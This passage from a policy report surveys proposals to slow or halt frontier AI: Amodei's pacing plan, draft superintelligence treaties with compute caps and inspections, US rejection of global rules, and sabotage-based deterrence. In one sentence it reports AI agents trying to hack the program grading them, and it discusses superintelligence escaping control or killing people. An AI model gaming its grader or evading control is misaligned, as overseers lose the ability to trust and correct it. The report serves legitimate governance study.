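| Ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Good | Bioterrorism would harm both countries |
| Testing by both sides before release for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and alignment | A standards body is feasible, but giving it real power is difficult | Either side could secretly deploy an untested model, for instance in its armed forces |
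| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Difficult but not impossible | Going a little slower costs little strategic advantage and may add a lot of safety |
| General slowdown or pause | Unlikely soon, though worth proposing | Secret cheating could overturn the balance of power |

Agreements are easier to reach when countries have less to gain by cheating. A country that secretly helped terrorists make a pathogen would gain almost nothing, while one that secretly kept training during a worldwide pause might gain a great deal. Unfortunately, the easiest agreements to reach also slow AI development the least, and a ban on AI-made bioweapons wouldn't delay training at all.

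Amodei compares the speed limit to the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the superpowers capped their missile forces but kept their ability to deter each other. SALT's negotiators could limit missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. The speed of AI research can't be observed this way, so a workable limit would need to apply to something inspectors can check, perhaps a fixed wait between finishing a model and using it to build the next. Amodei thinks that even if no formal deal is possible, sharing information about misaligned models would help by persuading each government that recklessness is against its own interest.

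### Who agreed, and to how much

The endorsements came within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the reply, Altman promised to match the commitment on independent evaluators but made no promise about speed. Musk also responded favourably. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft to the supporters. It lists Jensen Huang as a dissenter; his company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, and a slower race would presumably need fewer of them.

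Politicians in Washington were less supportive. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the US would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium, and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Bessent wanted the companies held accountable for what they create, but thought it important for the US to stay ahead.

On 29 September the administration and six American technology companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes it as advocating measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord is voluntary, and is neither a treaty nor an act of Congress. If one of the six companies removed its evaluators, the White House could complain and newspapers would notice,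 but a court would have nothing in the accord to enforce. The accord also leaves out China and any American developer that chose not to join.

### From voluntary steps to a law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation to close part of that gap. It has five principles:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Models must undergo testing and auditing.
- Embedded evaluators become a requirement.
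- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- The law governs the pace of the frontier as a whole.

The fourth principle is the easiest to put into numbers. After training a model that advances the frontier, a developer would have to wait before using it in research on more capable successors. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The company also postponed training its next model.

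The gap between 14 days and 60 or more is consistent with the view that a company acting alone can accept only a short delay, but would accept a longer one if the law imposed it on competitors as well. However, the proposed statute would be American, so Chinese developers could still use their new models immediately.

### Whether the companies should set the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts much of the diagnosis, including that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks why the industry should police itself. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race when the first essay appeared. It had had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public, while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A chief executive in that position has an obvious interest in rules that keep everyone roughly where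 they are.

Amodei's best reply is that he is asking for regulation, with a law that binds his company and outsiders who check on it. His motives matter much less if somebody else enforces the limits, but they still matter for the design, because Anthropic chose which limits to propose. His theory of a "race to the top" makes those motives harder to judge. He wants Anthropic to lead and competitors to copy its good practices, and he writes that this works better for the company in front, though "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whatever keeps Anthropic ahead can then also count as a contribution to safety. Karpf grants Amodei's sincerity for the sake of argument, but examining it would not let an outsider separate the company's advantage from its contribution to safety.

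Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news of the second essay. This is a small clue about cost, since investors may have been reacting to other things, but they evidently did not see the commitments as much of a sacrifice.

A related complaint is that any slowdown entrenches the leaders, but whether it does depends on its form. A limit on the most capable models holds back whoever is in front and lets the others catch up. A rule that slows every company in proportion preserves the ranking, and expensive audits can burden small developers more than large ones. Bans on chip sales and distillation entrench the leaders more, because they hold back the followers directly. Amodei promises that pacing need not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which reassures the US government but would draw objections from a Chinese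 competitor.

### Whether chip controls can go with cooperation

China's commerce ministry objected within two days, calling the first essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan also cites the researcher Xiang Ligang, who complained that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

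The commentator Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, concedes more. In 胡 (2026), *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, whose title describes the slowdown as a cage for Chinese AI, he grants that Amodei really does want to reduce the danger. But he thinks the plan is also aimed at cheap Chinese models, which he puts only three to six months behind. So even a reader who accepts the safety motive can see the offer as a trap. American critics have made a similar charge. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

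Amodei replies that the chip controls make a deal more likely, because they give the democracies leverage. This can work, but only if a government is willing to lift its controls in return for something such as inspections, since otherwise they give China no reason to sign. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of throttling China's progress to get a deal that limits both sides. Amodei's second essay instead recommends seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

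He does have a reason for not trading the controls away early. If verification is weak, America's lead protects it against Chinese cheating, so giving up that protection before inspections begin would be a serious risk. Washington could offer to relax the controls in stages as inspections proved reliable, which would keep most of the protection and give Beijing a reason to admit inspectors. It is unclear whether the administration would do so. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December, describes American policy as at a crossroads between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls.

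### Whether it would be slow enough

Amodei's slowdown is far too small, according to people who fear superintelligence more than he does. The statistician Olle Häggström had compared the first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when the only safe thing is to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

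If, as Häggström supposes, six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length proposed for the law, would add 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months, which is within the range Amodei says would make a great difference. Both totals are upper limits on what the waits alone would add, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

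Whether a year or so is enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks the theory is wrong. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary (Lifland, 2026).

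The two also disagree about the order of events. Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He says Anthropic would stop, however, if it believed that safe AI was impossible. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Lifland would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

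## The case for a treaty that halts superintelligence

Amodei hopes that a slowdown would delay critical AI capabilities by a year or two. Supporters of a halt think that is far too short. They want a treaty that bans building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, even if that takes decades.

### Why the halt would have to be worldwide

Scher and colleagues begin their case for a treaty with the claim that superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever builds it. A system far more capable than people might kill them deliberately, to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. The case for a treaty doesn't require that much certainty. Scher and colleagues consider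 even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Supporters of a treaty also argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. Nobody can tell from a model's hundreds of billions of weights why it made a particular choice or how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers still struggle to stop models from cheating on their tasks, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they tried to hack the program grading them. Controlling something smarter than its makers should be much harder, and a failure might leave nobody able to try again.

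The halt has to cover every country, because if only cautious developers stop, reckless ones will soon take the lead. It also has to start before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, limits on training can't contain the model, and governments would have to police every large computer that might run a copy.

Most of the disagreement is over whether researchers could learn to make superintelligence safe while development continues. Some developers hope that AI will do much of this research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that relying on stronger ones before it is solved would be dangerous. They argue that nobody should stake everyone's lives on this plan, though they don't claim to have proved that it would fail.

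A 10% risk makes doing nothing look indefensible, but it doesn't by itself favour a halt over a slowdown. That choice also depends on how much of the risk each would remove and whether countries would comply with a halt. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building it themselves. Those leaders would be deciding whether to defect in good faith.

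### The call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public is strongly in favour. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, as Bloomberg noted, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 71,000 people have signed, about 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to a commentary, *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the organisers' own polling found that 64% agreed with the proposal and 5% supported the status quo.

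Unlike the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, this statement sets no time limit, and governments could keep the ban even after both conditions were met. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met. If, in 2035, four-fifths of alignment researchers thought a new method was safe and the rest thought it would kill everyone, some governments would call that a consensus and others wouldn't. A government that went ahead could sincerely believe it had respected the prohibition.

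### What the draft agreement forbids and allows

Scher and colleagues present their draft as a description of what such a prohibition could look like in practice. It first appeared in November 2025, and then in conference proceedings in July 2026. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join, and every member would forbid superintelligence within its jurisdiction. Since nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, the draft uses compute as a stand-in for danger.

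| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Running a model that already exists | Allowed, on monitored chips if the cluster is large |
| New training run of up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report or approval |
| New training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
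| Further training of an older model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The cap is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when the draft was written, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Many had published the weights, so nobody could recall those models. The draft therefore lets people keep using them but limits how much anyone may retrain them.

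Scher and colleagues close the loophole in Miotti's definition of FLOP by counting operations in two ways and using the higher total, so a developer could not escape the cap by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Their definition of a training run also covers later refinement, which would settle the dispute over Corvia's model. But their 10²³ FLOP limit could cause a new dispute. Read literally, it applies to any refinement after a model's initial training, although they say in their commentary that it is meant for models older than the agreement. A company that refined a new model with 3×10²³ FLOP would violate the text and could cite the commentary in its defence.

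To enforce a cap, governments must know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI processor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state would have to move these clusters into declared facilities and register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory, and would normally refuse to sell them to states outside the agreement.

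The limit of 16 fits the training thresholds. At full capacity, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred would reach 10²⁴ in four months.

Limits on compute are not enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less, so the draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
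- methods for spreading training across scattered sites
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which they would monitor, and banned research, which states could not fund, host, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The closest voluntary precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

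### One company under the rules

A hypothetical developer called Tarn has 2,000 H100s in a data centre, three servers with eight chips each in its office basement, and a popular chatbot that it trained with 4×10²⁴ FLOP before the agreement.

The data centre goes on the register and can stay where it is once monitoring equipment is in place. The basement servers count too, because together they hold 24 chips. The draft forbids splitting up clusters to get under the limit, so Tarn moves the servers to a monitored facility and its staff log in from the office.

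Customers can keep using the chatbot. Tarn asks for approval to update it with recent information, which would take 5×10²² FLOP. Tarn also wants to improve the chatbot's reasoning with a further run of 2×10²³ FLOP, but that is over the limit for older models.

Tarn then plans a new, smaller model that needs 5×10²³ FLOP, or about three days of training at its data centre. Before starting, Tarn must report the expected compute and give officials supervised access to all its code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector must be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. They check that Tarn uses only techniques on an approved list. During training, officials may ask for copies of the model and can order a pause if its behaviour worries them.

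While preparing the run, one of Tarn's engineers finds a trick that would halve the compute. The trick isn't on the approved list, and finding more like it could count as banned research. Tarn reports it to its national agency through a secure channel and trains the model without it. A company in a state outside the agreement would not have to do either, though it would have trouble buying chips.

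### Who would run the agreement, and how a state could leave

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and could admit other members. It would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's Director-General could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

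An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more democratic. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and takes most decisions by majority, so the United States and China could be outvoted. The later draft removes that risk, which probably makes it easier for both to sign. But its council must approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. Each would have to rely more on its own intelligence services to watch the other.

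Other members, such as India or France, would have much less say. They could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but only the council, which two rivals would control, could amend the agreement. Its amendments would take effect without other members' consent.

The agreement would have no end date. A state could leave if "extraordinary events", a phrase from nuclear treaties, had put its supreme interests at risk. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face sanctions or, as a last resort, force if it tried to build superintelligence.

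These terms go well beyond those of older treaties, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. By design, they make lawful withdrawal useless to a state that wants to race, but they could also make secret cheating more attractive. If Arland feared that a rival was hiding chips, it would have little reason to announce its withdrawal and give up its own chips.

### A plainer cap and a conditional treaty

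Miotti's 2023 draft also sets a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹ upwards, but it is much shorter. States would negotiate an inspection agency later and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The draft bans human-level AI as well as superintelligence, but doesn't restrict research. In practice, it differs most by forbidding states to allow the possession or use of any system above the cap, as well as new training. Applied today, that would outlaw many models people already use, including ones whose weights are on computers all over the world.

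Other proposals differ widely on how much compute should trigger regulation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. They prefer a conditional treaty, which would let developers above a threshold continue unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. In that case, a network of national AI safety institutes would have the authority to pause the work. An earlier proposal in TIME, from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, would have the United States, China and others agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI gets too close to loss of control.

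A government that doubts the danger would find this easier to sign, because it would expect the pause never to come. But that postpones the argument over whether AI is dangerous until an expensive model is half finished, and tests may not settle it. Scholefield and colleagues report that evaluations can't certify that a model is safe, and that small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results substantially. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model may pass a test for a dangerous ability without being dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs do better with the model's help.

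In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) rejects waiting for another warning shot. Scher and colleagues likewise want conservative limits now, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A conditional treaty is better than none if its institutes can stop a run quickly, but it offers little protection against a danger that the tests miss.

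### When a halt would end

Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the conditions for lifting the halt might include an alignment field with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The agreement itself includes no test for when its purpose has been achieved.

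In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when success would end it. Their provisions for ending mostly cover how one unhappy member may leave. Finke compares seven ways of loosening or ending a cap on training compute, using four criteria. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real level of risk, even if companies try to game it, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used something similar successfully.

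| Way of loosening or ending the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A period without serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| An end date fixed in advance | Low | High | Medium | High |
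| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Every way of ending the halt has a weakness. A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers could spend the final year getting ready to race. If the halt ended after a period without serious incidents, someone who wanted it to continue could stage one. Years without incidents under a cap would also be weak evidence of what would happen without it.

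Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's readiness, scores highest for accuracy but is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which hired testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties to a treaty who had relied on the first result would have loosened the cap too soon.

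Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and recommends an agreement in two stages. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. Member states would have to approve those conditions, and if they couldn't agree, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. The plan resembles the path from the Vienna ozone convention to the Montreal Protocol, except that limits would apply from the start.

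Finke's treaty would let any member state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose that period with a scenario in mind where a state outside the treaty suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member would be free to respond by the time the outsider's data centre was ready. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing state give up its chips, to ensure that no state leaves in order to race.

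The two designs also differ in what happens when states disagree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the halt continues until both the United States and China agree to loosen it, so either can prolong it. Under Finke's, the halt ends after five years unless the members agree to extend it, so a state that wants to race may only need to wait. Anyone who accepts that superintelligence would probably be fatal should prefer the first. A government that is less sure might sign only the second, and if both powers signed it, it would do more than a permanent halt that neither had joined.

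### What the world would give up

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan. The world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They answer that existing models would keep running and that specialised systems could still improve. For example, a hospital could train a better model for reading scans, but it would have to wait for a general system that might develop new treatments on its own.

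Anyone who dies during a halt from a disease that better AI would have cured loses these benefits for good, though supporters can say that the benefits are only postponed. How much is lost depends on how long the halt lasts, and Scher and colleagues accept that a shorter pause, perhaps five years, might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leaders could shorten it later, but they might be unable to restart a halt that ended too early.

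### Whether the thresholds would last

If past trends continue, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would produce a model as good as one that took about 8×10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement began, which is about 27 times what DeepSeek-V3 took. The chip limit would fail even sooner. To keep the same protection, officials would have to cut it from 16 H100s to less than one within three years, so inspectors would have to look for single chips.

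This is why the treaty would ban research, but the ban would have to work very well. If it reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to one and a half times, the limit would still fall below one chip after about seven years, and the halt might need to last decades. A single breakthrough could use up much of those seven years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. Finke, who assumes a cap on compute alone, accepts that AI would keep improving under it.

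Existing models are a further problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they thought these models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so they focused on training and let the models run. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI's help with its own development had drastically sped up progress. An agreement signed now would also have to control what running models work on, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid because it requires more invasive monitoring. Without that control, a company could forbid its engineers to look for better training methods but still use its models to find them.

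### Surveillance and the abuse of power

The draft treaty would have governments gather AI chips into known places, track where certain researchers work, and interview them about what they are doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so the closest scrutiny would fall on relatively few people. A government could still use these powers against scientists it disliked, or widen the definition of banned research to include its critics' work.

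The treaty's proponents reply that the present course is more dangerous. If someone did build a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks superintelligence is near. Anyone who doesn't must weigh surveillance that would begin immediately against a tyranny that might never come. The proponents suggest limiting the new powers through measures such as a narrow legal scope and shared control, but the draft contains few such limits apart from its protections for whistleblowers.

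Smaller countries have another reason for concern. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, including information about training runs in other countries. A French company would disclose its methods to the home governments of its biggest competitors.

### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues admit there is no political will for their agreement, but a ban has some support in Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill goes further than the 2025 statement, which would allow superintelligence once its conditions were met. At the United Nations that week, world leaders called for restraint in the AI race. Aguirre (2026, *Statement*)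 welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said practical solutions were needed.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft argues that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change matters quickly. In the meantime, it proposes a gradual approach. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Next, they would open secure channels, tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The incident channel that the two governments discussed in 2026 belongs to the second stage, but the reported results of their talks include no limits on training.

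A gradual approach is more plausible than an immediate halt, and most arms control has developed that way. But it takes time, which the argument for a halt says the world may not have. Each year of preparation means more chips for inspectors to find and stronger models that the agreement, as drafted, would leave running.

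## The case for staying ahead or deterring rivals instead of signing

A worldwide halt would need American support, and the American government rejects binding global rules on AI. Some writers who take superintelligence seriously also distrust a treaty, because they think the world is safer with democracies in the lead than with an agreement that a rival might break. Others propose that states threaten sabotage against any country that tries to build superintelligence first.

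### Washington's refusal

White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios recalls that Vice President JD Vance used the 2025 summit in Paris to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Kratsios was blunter at the United Nations that September, saying "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (Axios, 2025). He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026, warning against "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

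The US administration worries that adversaries such as Russia and China could shape global AI standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Officials also doubt that existential risk from AI is real. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Kratsios called it an "ideological fixation".

Two days after meeting Xi at the White House in September 2026, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he calls a hoax, and ruled out working with China on the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He later said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working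 with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

The US refusal mainly concerns binding rules. In February 2026 the United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration, which Brookings (2026) took as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation. Nextgov reported that a State Department official also saw value in working with other countries on "real-world harms".

### The argument for a democratic lead

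Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The same year, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote all three in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue against them.

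People who hold this view argue that a treaty constrains only the countries that honour it. If Drusa had refused to sign the cap on training runs, the other countries might have carried on training and kept their lead. Because they stopped, Drusa could overtake them with its hidden chips. A democracy would probably also find it harder to cheat than an autocracy, since its engineers can talk to newspapers and its legislators can ask where the money went.

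A government might race to build superintelligence even if it believed the technology could kill everyone. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. American leaders consider these outcomes equally bad. Holding back therefore doubles the risk, and a government concerned only with national survival would build.

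On the same numbers, holding back would be the safer choice for that government if inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%. The argument for keeping a lead therefore depends heavily on how much a treaty could reduce cheating.

A milder version, which Amodei's slowdown among democracies relies on, treats the lead as time to test models before the most dangerous step and still finish first. But a lead helps safety only if whoever holds it is willing to give some of it up by slowing down, and Trump has promised to keep it. The temptation to carry on would probably be strongest just before that step, when winning seemed closest.

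### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

The most immediate risk of a race is war. A superintelligence would be decisive only if it could neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that saw the United States close to completing such a system would fear for its survival, and might attack data centres and chip factories while it still could. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an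 AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Rivals might not attack the leader if they didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be little reason to race them. The leader could try to hide its project, but huge data centres are hard to hide. If rivals held off because they expected to win, the race would be close and the leader would have no safety buffer. Better security could stop spies from stealing the model and erasing the leader's advantage, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack.

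The conditions that would give one country a decisive lead also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries would have time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive lead probably requires very rapid improvement. Rapid improvement also leaves researchers the least time to develop new ways of controlling the system, and a race encourages them to skip some of that work.

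Even if a country won the race and kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat every foreign army would also have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens. An American project could therefore end democracy in the United States, even if it was meant to protect democracy from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, the same kind of situation as Landemore's stag hunt. Their example gives each country these payoffs:

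| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so a country needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

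That conclusion depends on the payoffs, which are illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need more than 50% confidence. If it were worth 11, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects to keep control of superintelligence and values dominance highly could believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

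The White House can also avoid the trap by denying that superintelligence is dangerous or decisive. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American aim of a general lead in technology, which doesn't require such a race. But if superintelligence isn't decisive, the United States could tolerate coming second, and the case for refusing all limits on development is weaker. Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people like Aschenbrenner, who stress that the technology would be decisive.

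### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang also expect a race to provoke attacks, but they want to use the threat of attack as a deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power threatens to disable a rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

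Suppose China is about to hand its AI research over to a huge fleet of autonomous AI systems. If China keeps control of the result, it may be able to dominate the United States, and if it loses control, the United States is in danger anyway. American leaders can't rely on Chinese promises, so they have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. They might begin by covertly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to strikes on data centres. They could escalate further by attacking targets unrelated to AI. Foreseeing this, China would choose not to start. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* also puts China in the lead, but the reasoning applies equally to an American project.

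The name echoes mutual assured destruction, which rests on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear case as a formula. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is a cost the attacker pays either way. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, a strike with a 10% chance of success pays only for a prize worth more than 9,100. At a 1% chance, the prize must exceed 100,000. As long as each side's weapons can survive an attack, waiting is fairly safe.

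A race to human-level AI and beyond has no such safeguard. In the model, a country that finishes first and keeps control can prevent retaliation, and if it loses control, the country that waited is ruined too. MAIM is meant to fill this gap by moving the attack earlier, while the project is still vulnerable.

Deterrence requires that rivals be able to monitor and sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think current projects are exposed enough, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most developers have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security must keep models away from terrorists and other groups while letting rival governments watch and sabotage the work. That leaves a narrow range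 of acceptable security, and it conflicts with Amodei's plan to protect model weights from theft.

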